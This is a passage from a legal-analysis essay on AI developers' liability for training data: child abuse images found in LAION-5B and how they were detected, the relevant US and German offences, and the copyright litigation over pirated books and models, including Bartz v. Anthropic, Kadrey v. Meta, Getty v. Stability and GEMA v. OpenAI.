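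PhotoDNA can match only images that have already been catalogued. To look for uncatalogued images, Thiel ran unmatched candidates through a classifier built by Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and sent the highest-scoring to the Canadian Centre. He also compared the exact fingerprints in the dataset's metadata with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of such material. This comparison could find only unaltered copies of the listed files.

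Thiel's search produced 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. He considered this a significant undercount because the industry's lists of known images are incomplete, LAION's classifier had missed some pornography, and he had no access to the pictures that LAION originally downloaded. About 30 per cent of the links he checked were already dead, and he expected links to abuse images to stop working sooner than most. He told Hendrix that the true figure was probably at least 30 per cent higher, and that his "gut feeling" was two to five times what he had found.

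### Who had been warned

LAION knew of the risk before it released anything. Schuhmann said in August 2021 that LAION was filtering for illegal content because it could not guarantee that Common Crawl was free of it. Later that year, a researcher asked in LAION's public chat how the group handled such material. Richard Vencu, its lead engineer, replied that distributing a link to child pornography could probably "be deemed illegal". He added that LAION had tried to remove such links but "there's no guarantee all of them are out", as 404 Media later reported.

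In October 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe published the first outside audit, *Multimodal datasets*. They typed ordinary words into a search page for LAION-400M and got back pornography and scenes of rape. They warned that large web datasets capture "illegal content, such as images of sexual abuse", but did not report a confirmed child abuse image.

Their audit also gave LAION a reason to doubt its filter. Of 34,516 entries with the word "Desi" (South Asian) in the caption, 11,782 also had a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or web address. LAION's software had tagged only 164 of those as NSFW and 9,327 as "unlikely". The audit's word search was crude, since it counted words like "hot" and "adult", but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The gap mattered for children because LAION checked captions for words about children only if it had already tagged the picture "NSFW"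 or "unsure".

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), Google's paper on its image generator Imagen, acknowledges that the training data included LAION-400M and cites Birhane and colleagues' audit of the dataset as one reason for not releasing the model. Thiel's study says that Imagen's developers carried out an audit themselves, but the paper credits the audit to Birhane and colleagues and adds no new finding about the dataset. It shows that a large developer had read the audit's warning by May 2022 and acted on it.

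In August 2022, someone reported an entry in LAION-5B to Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, because its caption described "something related to pedophilia". Seven months later, an engineer who had worked on the dataset replied that the link was dead and that they had removed the entry anyway. According to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April 2023. Meanwhile, the dataset had won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. According to Gupta's *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* (2024), reviewers had raised severe ethical concerns about harmful material but recommended acceptance, partly because LAION would share the dataset anyway.

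All this is good evidence that LAION was aware of a risk, but weaker evidence that it knew the datasets contained child abuse images, because nearly every warning was general. As late as November 2023, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), another academic audit, summarised earlier findings on LAION-400M as explicit images, pornography and stereotypes, without mentioning child abuse. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, wrote publicly before Thiel's study that people had spent a lot of time looking for child abuse images and found none. A developer that read her post could honestly have believed the filters had worked. The exception is the report of August 2022, which identified a particular entry. The seven-month delay reflects badly on whoever received the report, but an entry with a dead link proves little about the rest of the dataset.

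### Withdrawal, cleaning and later finds

LAION learned of Thiel's results from Bloomberg journalists a day before he published them, and took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023. It complained afterwards that Stanford had told the press first, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. In its notice, LAION (2023) also passed on a point from its discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that European data protection law requires the immediate deletion of such images. LAION urged everyone who held the dataset to delete or clean it.

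Deleting only the few thousand suspected links would have published a list of addresses where people could find abuse images, because the repositories that host datasets keep a record of every change. LAION (2024) therefore removed the suspected links together with tens of millions of others in Re-LAION-5B, released in August 2024. Developers can compare their old copy with the new list and delete any entries that are no longer there, without learning which ones were illegal.

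To find the suspected links, LAION used about 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports abuse images, as well as Thiel's own. The three lists produced 1,129, 18 and 1,714 matches, or 2,236 without overlaps. LAION calls this a strict upper bound and argues that it refutes claims of "many thousands" of links. But it is an upper bound only for images that those organisations had already catalogued, and exact fingerprints miss any altered copy, so the count doesn't rule out Thiel's guess of two to five times more. LAION more convincingly points out that many of the 2,236 links were probably dead by then.

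Thiel praised the cleaned version but also wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from public download that week.

Fortune (2023) pointed out that Thiel had scanned only LAION-5B. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced that it had found about 680 known or suspected abuse images in another dataset, NudeNet, which has more than 700,000 pictures and which researchers use to train nudity detectors. That is nearly one in a thousand, compared with roughly one in two million for LAION-5B. A developer that deliberately gathers sexual images from the open web should expect a much higher rate than one that gathers everything.

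Developers have also begun to search their own data. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports during 2025 about suspected child abuse images in material it had collected for AI training. Amazon said it had removed the files before training and had set its scanner to err on the side of flagging too much, so the number of real images is uncertain. NCMEC complained that Amazon had not said where the images came from, which made the reports of little use to the police. Even allowing for false alarms, a company that now downloads large parts of the web without scanning them will struggle to claim it did not know they might contain such images.

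### The probability for a dataset and for a file

The 3,226 suspected entries make up about one in 1.8 million of the entries in LAION-5B. If a developer draws *n* entries at random, the chance of including at least one suspected entry is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the suspected fraction, about 0.55 per million. That chance is about 42 per cent for a million entries and 99.6 per cent for ten million.

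The answer for a million entries depends heavily on which count is right. The last row of the table is based on the top of Thiel's range, which is five times 3,226.

| Illegal entries in LAION-5B | Rate per million | Chance of at least one in a random million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,008 (confirmed by outside organisations) | 0.17 | 16% |
| 2,236 (removed by LAION) | 0.38 | 32% |
| 3,226 (suspected by Thiel) | 0.55 | 42% |
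| 16,130 (five times Thiel's figure) | 2.76 | 94% |

The calculation assumes that every suspected entry is illegal and that all the links work. If links to abuse images stop working sooner than others, a collection downloaded later will contain fewer of these images. The calculation also assumes a random draw, but most developers select pictures by language, size or quality, and many remove pornography. LAION found that the classifier scores in the metadata gave the overwhelming majority of its matches a probability above 0.99 of being unsafe. A developer that dropped every entry with a high score would therefore have avoided most of the illegal images, while one that kept only those entries would have collected far more of them than the table suggests.

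Someone who had read Thiel's study and held a full copy of the pictures in 2024 easily met the Model Penal Code's "high probability" test for knowing that the copy contained illegal images. It is arguable whether they would have met it with a random million entries, and the probability that any one file was illegal was negligible.

Narrowing the search raises the probability that each file is illegal, but slowly at first. LAION removed about 176 million entries with high scores from the safer of the two versions of Re-LAION-5B. Even if all 3,226 suspected entries were among them, only about one in 55,000 would be illegal. Among the nearest neighbours that Thiel checked in one segment, 88 out of 1,954 matched, or about one in 22. A developer running the same search would have had a very good reason to investigate those files, but the probability for each one was still under 5 per cent. Only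 a match with a known image, or a reviewer's confirmation, makes it likely that a particular file is illegal.

### The federal offences

Two overlapping provisions of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, sections 2252 and 2252A, cover images of child sexual abuse. Under section 2252, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly transported, received, distributed, sold or possessed a picture, that it shows a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct, and that making it involved a real minor. The offence also requires a connection with interstate or foreign commerce, which an internet download normally provides. Each offence includes the word "knowingly", and since *X-Citement Video* prosecutors have had to prove that the defendant knew the people shown were minors.

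Receiving or distributing such images carries at least five years in prison and up to 20. Simple possession has no minimum for a first offence and a maximum of ten years, or 20 if the picture shows a child who is under 12 or has not reached puberty. A developer receives a file only once, when it downloads it, so if it did not know then what the file was, it has not knowingly received it. Possession continues for as long as the file stays on the server, so a developer that later learns what the file is can become guilty of possessing it. The possession offence also covers anyone who "knowingly accesses with intent to view", but that hardly describes engineers whose software processes billions of pictures they do not intend to see.

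Section 2252's wording gives prosecutors a better argument about whole collections than a general test of knowledge would. It punishes knowing possession of books, films or "other matter which contain any visual depiction" of child abuse. In *United States v. Lacy* (1997), the Ninth Circuit treated a hard drive and disks as the "matter" and required the defendant to know that they contained such images. On that reading, a developer that knows its storage contains at least one illegal picture may not need to know which one. The defence would answer that Congress was thinking of people who collect these images, not of people who know a statistical fact about billions of files. A court would probably look for a narrower reading, though the text doesn't require one.

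A link probably does not count as possession. The federal definition of a visual depiction includes stored data that someone can convert into a picture. A web address is not such data, because the picture is on someone else's server and disappears if the owner deletes it. In *United States v. Navrestad* (2008), the highest US military court overturned the conviction for distributing child pornography of a soldier who had sent a link to an online folder. 404 Media nevertheless described the legal status of links as unclear in 2023. Someone who shares a link to help another person obtain the image could still face a charge of aiding that person's crime.

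A developer may delete the pictures but keep the trained model's weights, which raises a similar question. Gupta, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that weights are probably not a "visual depiction" under current law, even though a model can memorise some training images closely enough to reproduce them. He wants Congress to change this. A prosecutor might already argue that a memorised picture is data that someone can convert into an image, but would have to show that the model could reproduce it.

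Section 2252 has a narrow defence for people who come across a few illegal images. The defendant must have possessed fewer than three "matters" containing such images. They must also have acted promptly and in good faith, either destroying every image or reporting the images to the police and giving officers access, without letting anybody else see them. If a hard drive is one matter, the defence could in theory cover a drive with thousands of illegal images. Prosecutors can avoid this by charging the developer under section 2252A, where the equivalent defence counts images and would not protect a developer who had a full copy of LAION-5B.

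Section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), separately requires a provider to report to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence. Constructive knowledge is not enough, and the law does not require providers to monitor or search what they store. The legal database PolicyRisk gives the current maximum fines for knowingly failing to report as $850,000 for a first offence by a service with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for a smaller one. For a repeat offence, the maximums are $1 million and $850,000 respectively.

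"Provider" here means a company that offers electronic communication, storage or computing services to the public. Hugging Face probably qualifies because it stores other people's files. A company that runs a chatbot may qualify as one with respect to what its users upload, but it is less clear whether the duty extends to training data the company gathered itself. A university laboratory with a copy of LAION-5B is normally not a provider.

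### The publisher, the downloader and the keeper

LAION published the web addresses of images, so its best defense against a distribution charge is that it distributed no images. That defense would not cover the pictures it downloaded while building the datasets or its internal copy of LAION-400M. For those, an American prosecutor would have to prove knowledge. Vencu's chat message shows that he thought some illegal links might remain, but awareness of a risk is closer to recklessness than to knowledge. The filters also help LAION, because trying to remove illegal images, however clumsily, does not look like avoiding the truth.

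LAION is a German organisation, and its main legal exposure would be under German law. German criminal law generally treats conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*) as intent. A person has conditional intent if they see a result as possible and accept it, even if they don't think it probable. Vencu's message would therefore be more useful to a German prosecutor. The defence would again rely on the filters, this time as evidence that LAION had not accepted the result.

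A developer that downloaded the pictures before December 2023 was in a different position because it certainly held images. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset "absolutely" had CSAM, unless they had taken extraordinary measures. If the developer had never heard of the problem, it lacked knowledge, and missing Birhane and colleagues' warning would at most make it negligent. If it had read the audit, it knew of a risk and perhaps of a high probability, but willful blindness would also require a deliberate step to avoid confirming that belief. Marcus Rogers, a cybersecurity specialist at Purdue University, told 404 Media that companies "just don't want to know". His impression of the industry is not serious evidence against a particular company, though an internal email showing that attitude there would be.

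Some developers had filtered the data they downloaded. Stability AI, which funded LAION-5B's development, told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered subset and that Runway, not Stability, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the filter removed the entries with the highest scores, an honest belief that no abuse images remained would also have been reasonable.

A developer that read about Thiel's study and kept its full copy of the images faces the greatest legal risk. It knew that the collection almost certainly contained illegal images, and since August 2024 it has been able to remove the suspected ones by comparing its copy with Re-LAION-5B. If it does nothing, it can no longer argue that cleaning was impossible. It can argue only that knowing about the collection is different from knowing about a file, which is the unresolved question about "matter". A manager who had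 read the study and forbade staff to make the comparison, so that nobody would learn the result, would come close to meeting the *Global-Tech* test for willful blindness. A developer that kept only the list of links faces little risk under the possession offence. One that made the comparison and deleted the images missing from Re-LAION-5B has a good claim to have acted in good faith.

In 2023, 404 Media found no precedent on who is responsible when a scraping tool collects illegal images, and no prosecution of LAION, Stability AI or any holder of the dataset has become public since. Thiel told Hendrix that the relevant laws usually concern "something a bit more intentional" than a thousand images among nearly six billion. That probably explains why prosecutors have shown no interest. They might still win such a case, so a developer that keeps a copy is relying partly on their choosing not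 to bring one.

### The risk in searching and testing

Fear of these laws has discouraged people from looking for such images. 404 Media wrote that even accidental possession is a federal crime, and Thiel told Hendrix that anyone who found the images would have been legally required to report them. Both statements overstate the law, because possession must be knowing and the duty to report falls on providers. But a researcher who isn't a lawyer could easily believe them, and would not find the actual law very reassuring either.

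A successful scan turns a developer's general suspicion into a list of illegal files. The developer then knowingly possesses those files, usually more of them than the statutory defence allows. A provider that reports to NCMEC must preserve the material for a year, and federal law largely protects it from prosecution for doing so. No equivalent rule covers a university laboratory. Deleting the files at once may destroy evidence that could help identify a child, but keeping them for the police means continuing to possess them.

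Researchers have found ways around the problem. Thiel sent addresses to a service that fetched the pictures, and LAION compared fingerprints without opening any links. Others have official permission. Rogers and a colleague at Purdue have law-enforcement status and work in a secure police facility. The Internet Watch Foundation has an agreement with prosecutors in England and Wales that lets it view and hold images for its work. Bryce Westlake, a criminologist who spoke to 404 Media, sends some of his research to colleagues in Canada, where the law makes exceptions for such work. These arrangements work for a few specialists, but a small company with a new dataset cannot easily set one up.

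Testing a finished model can be even riskier. If a tester asks for an abuse image and the model produces one, the tester has made a picture that may be illegal to create or possess. Researchers therefore use substitutes. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tests safeguards on a harmless subject, children wearing glasses, because possessing the real material is illegal. A result for glasses may not carry over to abuse images, and nobody can lawfully check whether it does.

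*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) offers a method for judging whether someone has fine-tuned an image generator on harmful material, including CSAM, without making the model generate anything. The researchers neither trained on CSAM nor held models specialised in it. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) also examines weights instead of pictures, specifically the weights of LoRAs, small add-on files that specialise a model. Such methods could help websites that host models find those built for abuse. They are less useful to developers of general-purpose models, who want to know whether their ordinary products can make these images.

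In November 2025 the British government proposed a more direct solution, an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce abuse images, subject to safeguards. Authorising named testers carries less risk of misuse than a general research exemption, which collectors of abuse images could use as an excuse, but it would do little for developers that never apply.

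In the United States, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act in 2025, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on screening training data. Gupta would go further and impose strict liability for releasing web-scale datasets that nobody has vetted. Strict liability would remove the advantage of not knowing what a dataset contains, but it could also stop non-profits from publishing datasets at all, and Thiel was able to search LAION-5B only because it was public. Neither proposal solves the immediate problem for a laboratory that wants to check a copy it already has. The laboratory needs a rule that lets it keep what it finds long enough to report it.

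## Copyrighted works copied from pirate libraries

Direct copyright infringement, unlike the crime of possessing child abuse images, does not depend on what the copier knew. A developer that downloads a million books, honestly believing they are all out of copyright, has infringed the copyright in every book that is still protected, unless it can show fair use.

Several developers took books from shadow libraries, online collections notorious for distributing copyrighted works without permission. The authors who sued them therefore had good evidence of what employees knew, but that evidence has had little influence on rulings about liability so far. Knowledge does affect how much a developer has to pay, whether prosecutors could charge it, and whether it has broken a separate rule about copyright notices. Judges disagree about whether knowledge also affects fair use.

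### Where the Copyright Act asks what the copier knew

A copyright owner can ask for statutory damages instead of proving its losses. The court sets the amount within limits in section 504(c) of the Copyright Act, ordinarily $750 to $30,000 for each work. If the infringement was willful, the maximum rises to $150,000. If the infringer did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was infringing, the minimum falls to $200. Because damages are set per work, five copies of one novel lead to one award. To qualify for statutory damages, the owner must normally have registered the copyright before the infringement began or within three months of publication.

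A developer that downloads published books will seldom qualify for the $200 tier. Under section 401(d), a defendant usually cannot reduce damages by claiming innocent infringement if the copies it had access to carried a proper copyright notice, as nearly all commercial books do.

In civil cases, the Ninth Circuit treats infringement as willful if the defendant knew it was infringing, or was reckless or willfully blind about the owner's rights. Infringement is not willful if the defendant reasonably and in good faith believed its copying was lawful, so proof that a developer's staff knew a library was pirated is strong but not conclusive evidence of willfulness. A finding of willfulness raises the maximum statutory damages but not the minimum, so a jury could still award $750 a book.

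Under section 506, copyright infringement is a crime only if it is willful. The infringer must also have acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, copied or distributed works worth more than $1,000 at retail within 180 days, or put an unreleased work online. A company that downloads a shadow library to build a commercial product would easily meet the first two conditions, so a prosecutor's main obstacle would be proving willfulness. Under the statute, evidence of copying is not enough by itself to prove it. In *United States v. Liu* (2013), the Ninth Circuit required proof that the defendant, who ran a disc-copying business, knew he was acting illegally. American prosecutors charged the founders of Z-Library, a shadow library, in 2022, but a developer whose lawyers had advised it that training was fair use would be much harder to convict.

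Section 1202(b) protects copyright management information, which includes a work's title, its author's name and its copyright notice. A person violates it by intentionally removing such information without permission, while knowing that the removal will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" infringement. In a civil case, reasonable grounds to know this are enough. A plaintiff must therefore prove two mental states, one about the removal and one about its effect. For example, an engineer might delete copyright pages because almost identical text appears in thousands of books and would waste computing time. That removal is intentional, but the engineer may not have thought about hiding anything. Plaintiffs still bring these claims because damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation and the owner need not have registered the work.

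### Bartz v. Anthropic

In August 2024, the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the company's fair-use defence in his *Order on Fair Use* in June 2025.

According to the order, the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, or LibGen. In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup wrote that Mann knew the first two collections were pirated and that Anthropic knew the third was too. The company could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog".

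According to an internal document, Anthropic later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons". It still kept the books. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey emailed some large publishers about licences and then let the conversations lapse. His team instead bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

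No jury heard this evidence. Alsup was deciding Anthropic's request for judgment without a trial, so he accepted the authors' version of the facts. For the purposes of that request only, Anthropic also accepted that it had acted in bad faith.

American courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: its purpose and character, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Alsup applied them separately to three things Anthropic did with the books.

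Alsup held that training was fair use because it served a very different purpose from reading the books. The authors had not alleged that Claude ever gave a user an infringing copy, and Anthropic had added software to stop it from doing so. Alsup assumed that the underlying models had memorised much of the text, but still found the training fair. He compared the models to readers who absorb great books and then write their own. The authors also argued that Claude would flood the market with competing works. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same effect, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition.

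Scanning the purchased books was fair use for the narrower reason that Anthropic had paid for each print copy, replaced it with a digital copy that took up less space, and did not share either one.

Alsup found that all four factors counted against the pirated library. Anthropic kept books it had decided never to use for training, and planned to "store everything forever". Hundreds of engineers could make copies from the collection for other purposes. He concluded that building a permanent library was a use in itself and that each pirated copy replaced one Anthropic could have bought. He also doubted whether any developer could justify pirating a book that was on sale, even if it trained on the book at once and then deleted it, but he said he was not basing his decision on that doubt.

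The order gave Anthropic judgment on training and scanning but left the claims over the pirated library for trial, including whether any infringement was willful. Alsup added that buying a book after stealing it would not remove liability for the theft, although it might reduce the damages.

### The price of 482,460 books

In July 2025 Alsup allowed the case to proceed as a class action for copyright owners of books in LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. The parties agreed to settle the following month, and Anthropic promised to pay $1.5 billion. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, but the settlement lists only 482,460 works because it excludes duplicates and books that lacked a standard identifying number or a timely copyright registration.

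The table multiplies that number of works by each statutory limit. This assumes that Anthropic would have lost on every work and that a jury would have awarded the same amount for each.

| Basis | Per work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for innocent infringement | $200 | $96.5 million |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $361.8 million |
| Settlement | about $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
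| Maximum for willful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The settlement is about four times the ordinary minimum and 2 per cent of the willful maximum. Even without finding willful infringement, a jury could have awarded nearly ten times what Anthropic agreed to pay. The number of books alone therefore gave the company a strong reason to settle. Evidence of what its founders knew increased the risk, since it could have raised the maximum fivefold and would probably have encouraged a jury to choose a high figure within the range.

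A jury might well have found willfulness. Anthropic's best answer would have been that it believed copying for AI training was fair use, whatever the source. Another judge of the same court largely accepted that argument two days after Alsup's order, which suggests the belief was at least reasonable. But Anthropic would have had to show that it held this belief in 2021 and 2022 and that the belief covered keeping books it would never train on, and its later doubts "for legal reasons" would not have helped.

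Alsup has since retired. His successor in the case, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the settlement and entered final judgment on 20 July 2026 (Authors Guild, *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, 2026). She overruled all 53 objections (Pawlak, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, 2026). The owners of 1,802 works, about 0.4 per cent of the total, had opted out and can still bring their own claims.

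Owners claimed payment for 440,490 works, or 91.3 per cent, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Unclaimed shares go to the other claimants, so each owner's payment depends on the number of claims as well as the lawyers' fees. The court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approved only part of the requested fees, and Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* puts the approved fees at $101 million. That leaves about $3,176 for each claimed work before other expenses, close to the $3,000 that AP (2026) reported. The first payments, about 70 per cent of each owner's award, were scheduled for the week of 23 November 2026, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

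The appeal that Law360 reports comes from two law firms that received no share of the fees. Because Anthropic settled, the Ninth Circuit will not review Alsup's fair-use ruling in this case. According to AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*, the settlement releases Anthropic from claims over its acquisition, retention and use of the listed pirated books before 25 August 2025, but not from claims over future training or over what Claude produces.

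### Kadrey v. Meta

Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman, Junot Díaz and ten other authors sued Meta over Llama, its family of language models. Judge Vince Chhabria, who sits on the same court as Alsup, ruled on Meta's fair-use defence on 25 June 2025 in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025).

Meta first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But the company found that most publishers did not hold the necessary rights, which belonged to individual authors. Some publishers ignored Meta's approaches, and only one proposed a price. In October 2022 Meta downloaded LibGen to find out whether its books improved Llama, and planned to license those books or similar ones if they did.

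In spring 2023, after its licensing effort failed and the question reached its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies. It then confirmed that LibGen contained most of the books it could have licensed from certain publishers, and gave up on licensing. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, which combines several shadow libraries. In all, it obtained at least 666 copies of the thirteen authors' books.

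Chhabria quotes employees on how much they wanted books, including one who thought it "really important for us to get books data ASAP". The plaintiffs' lawyers had found more damaging messages, which became public in early 2025. An engineer remarked that torrenting from a corporate laptop did not feel right. (Torrenting is a way of sharing files in which people download pieces of a file from one another and, by default, upload pieces too.) Another employee thought that using pirated material should be beyond the company's ethical threshold, and a memo described LibGen as a dataset "we know to be pirated".

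These messages are good evidence that Meta knew where the books came from. Because the decision had reached Zuckerberg, the plaintiffs would hardly have needed to combine the knowledge of junior employees to show what the company knew. The messages are weaker evidence that anyone believed training on the books was illegal, since an employee can find something distasteful or embarrassing without thinking it illegal. They would have mattered most in a dispute about damages for willful infringement, but the case never reached that question because Chhabria held that the copying was fair use.

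Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, but thought market harm mattered more. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but neither side's expert could get it to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of them. They also claimed lost fees for licensing their books as training data. Chhabria answered that copyright does not entitle them to that market, because otherwise every owner could defeat fair use by pointing to the fee the user had not paid.

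Chhabria thought a third argument could have won: that Llama would help people produce so many competing books that human authors would sell fewer. The plaintiffs had barely made this argument and offered no evidence for it. He also criticised Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, because a child who learns to write cannot quickly produce countless books. He expected authors with better evidence to win often, and stressed that his ruling bound only these thirteen plaintiffs. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a summary in its index of fair-use cases, records the outcome as "Fair use found", which is correct but could mislead someone who reads only that line.

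The ruling also rejected the authors' claim that Meta had stripped copyright notices from books so that Llama would not reproduce them and reveal its sources. In March 2025 Chhabria had found this plausible enough for the claim to continue, but in June he reasoned that if training on the books was fair use, Meta had no infringement to conceal. On that reasoning, a section 1202(b) claim fails when the developer's fair-use defence succeeds. In another case, Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed an artist's claim that Meta had removed such information from art used for training. The artist may try again, so that decision does not settle what Meta did.

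The claims still pending in *Kadrey* concern books that Meta allegedly uploaded to other people while torrenting, including a claim that Meta helped those people infringe by doing so. Meta now argues that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, according to Van der Sar in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. The authors ordinarily cannot appeal the ruling on training until the court resolves these claims.

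In October 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to identify everyone who chose LibGen or Anna's Archive as a source of books or decided to use torrents. Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it later deleted. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) reports that the order covers *Kadrey* and four related lawsuits. If Meta loses any of them, the plaintiffs could use those names to find the best evidence of willfulness.

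### Whether bad faith defeats fair use

The Supreme Court wrote in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985) that fair use "presupposes good faith and fair dealing". The case concerned a magazine that had published extracts from a stolen manuscript of President Gerald Ford's memoirs. The Court has since retreated from that view. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021) it said it was justifiable to be sceptical that bad faith has any role, and in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) it told judges to look at what a copier objectively did with a work instead of what the copier intended. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind both Alsup and Chhabria, said in 2007 that anyone claiming fair use must act in a way generally compatible with good faith, and it has not revisited the point since *Warhol*.

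Alsup followed *Warhol* and said that he did not base his decision on Anthropic's bad faith. He still used what its employees had written as evidence of what the books were for. The plan to keep everything "forever" hurt Anthropic because it proved that the company had built a general library. A company that sincerely believed it was entitled to such a library would also have lost.

Chhabria called the law unsettled but doubted that bad faith should matter much. He reasoned that fair use exists to allow new works that do not replace the originals, and a copier's morals do not affect whether readers will treat its product as a replacement. Even if bad faith did count, he thought, it would not have changed the result for Meta. He also refused to let the word "piracy" decide the case, since a fair-use inquiry is meant to determine whether the copying was unlawful. Meta's choice of source would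 have counted against it if its downloads had supported the shadow libraries, for example through advertising revenue, but the plaintiffs had no evidence of this.

Both judges largely set aside what the developers knew, but they reached different results on the downloads, partly because the facts differed. Anthropic kept books that it had no plans to train on, while the authors suing Meta could not prove that any of its downloads had served a purpose other than training. The judges also disagree about the law. If a developer downloaded LibGen, trained on every book in it and deleted them all within a week, Chhabria would judge the download by its final purpose, and would probably allow it unless the authors could prove harm to their market. Alsup's remarks suggest that he would call the download infringement no matter how quickly the developer deleted the books.

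Authors can fairly object that Chhabria's approach treats a company that knowingly uses a pirate site no worse than one deceived by its data supplier. The usual answer is that the Copyright Act already accounts for culpability in its damages tiers. This is sensible because it lets a judge decide whether a use harms authors without first holding a trial about what engineers believed. But if fair use succeeds, the court never reaches damages, so a developer pays nothing even if it cynically chose to use a pirate library.

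### A model as an infringing copy in London and Munich

In November 2025, two European courts decided cases in which the developer's state of mind had a clearer role. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim that training had infringed its copyright because it could not prove that any of the training took place in the United Kingdom. Its main remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which in English law covers importing or dealing in infringing copies made elsewhere.

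Under English law, an importer is liable only if it knows or has reason to believe that the article is an infringing copy. English courts find reason to believe when the importer knew facts that would lead a reasonable person to that belief, even if the importer did not draw the conclusion itself. Facts that would only make a reasonable person suspicious are not enough. The English rule is therefore stricter on importers than a rule that requires actual knowledge, but less strict than American direct infringement, which requires no knowledge.

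Getty's copyright claim failed because Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy, as they did not store Getty's pictures and never had. What Stability knew therefore made no difference. The judge did accept that something intangible, such as a model, could be an "article". Getty won only a limited trade mark claim, over generated images that showed its watermarks. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy.

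A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached the opposite conclusion about OpenAI's models. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced when given simple prompts. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as copying. It also held that the German exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them, did not cover lyrics that remained in a finished model. The two courts had different evidence, since ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics while the London judge found no stored pictures in Stable Diffusion.

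Under German law, a copyright owner can obtain an order against further infringement without proving fault, but damages require intent or negligence. The Munich court found OpenAI at least negligent and therefore liable for damages in principle. GEMA did not have to prove that OpenAI wanted its models to memorise lyrics or knew that they had memorised these nine songs.

OpenAI had argued that its users were responsible for the outputs because they had typed the requests. The court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and run the service, while the users had done little more than ask for song lyrics. The case might be harder if a user had written an elaborate prompt to get around OpenAI's safeguards. The judgment was not final when delivered, and OpenAI could appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court.

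## Liability for copyright infringement by others after Cox v. Sony

OpenAI argued in a Munich court that its users were responsible for the song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. An American court would treat that argument as a matter of secondary liability. If the user is the one who infringes, a copyright owner can hold the developer liable only for encouraging, helping or controlling that user. The owner must also prove that the user infringed, so the claim fails if the user's copying was fair use.

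American courts recognise two forms of secondary liability in copyright: contributory infringement, which depends on the defendant's mental state, and vicarious liability, which depends on the defendant's control over the infringer and financial interest in the infringement. For about half a century, lower courts held defendants liable for contributory infringement if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. In March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected that test and required proof that the defendant intended its service to be used for infringement.

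### From *Ben-Hur* to file sharing

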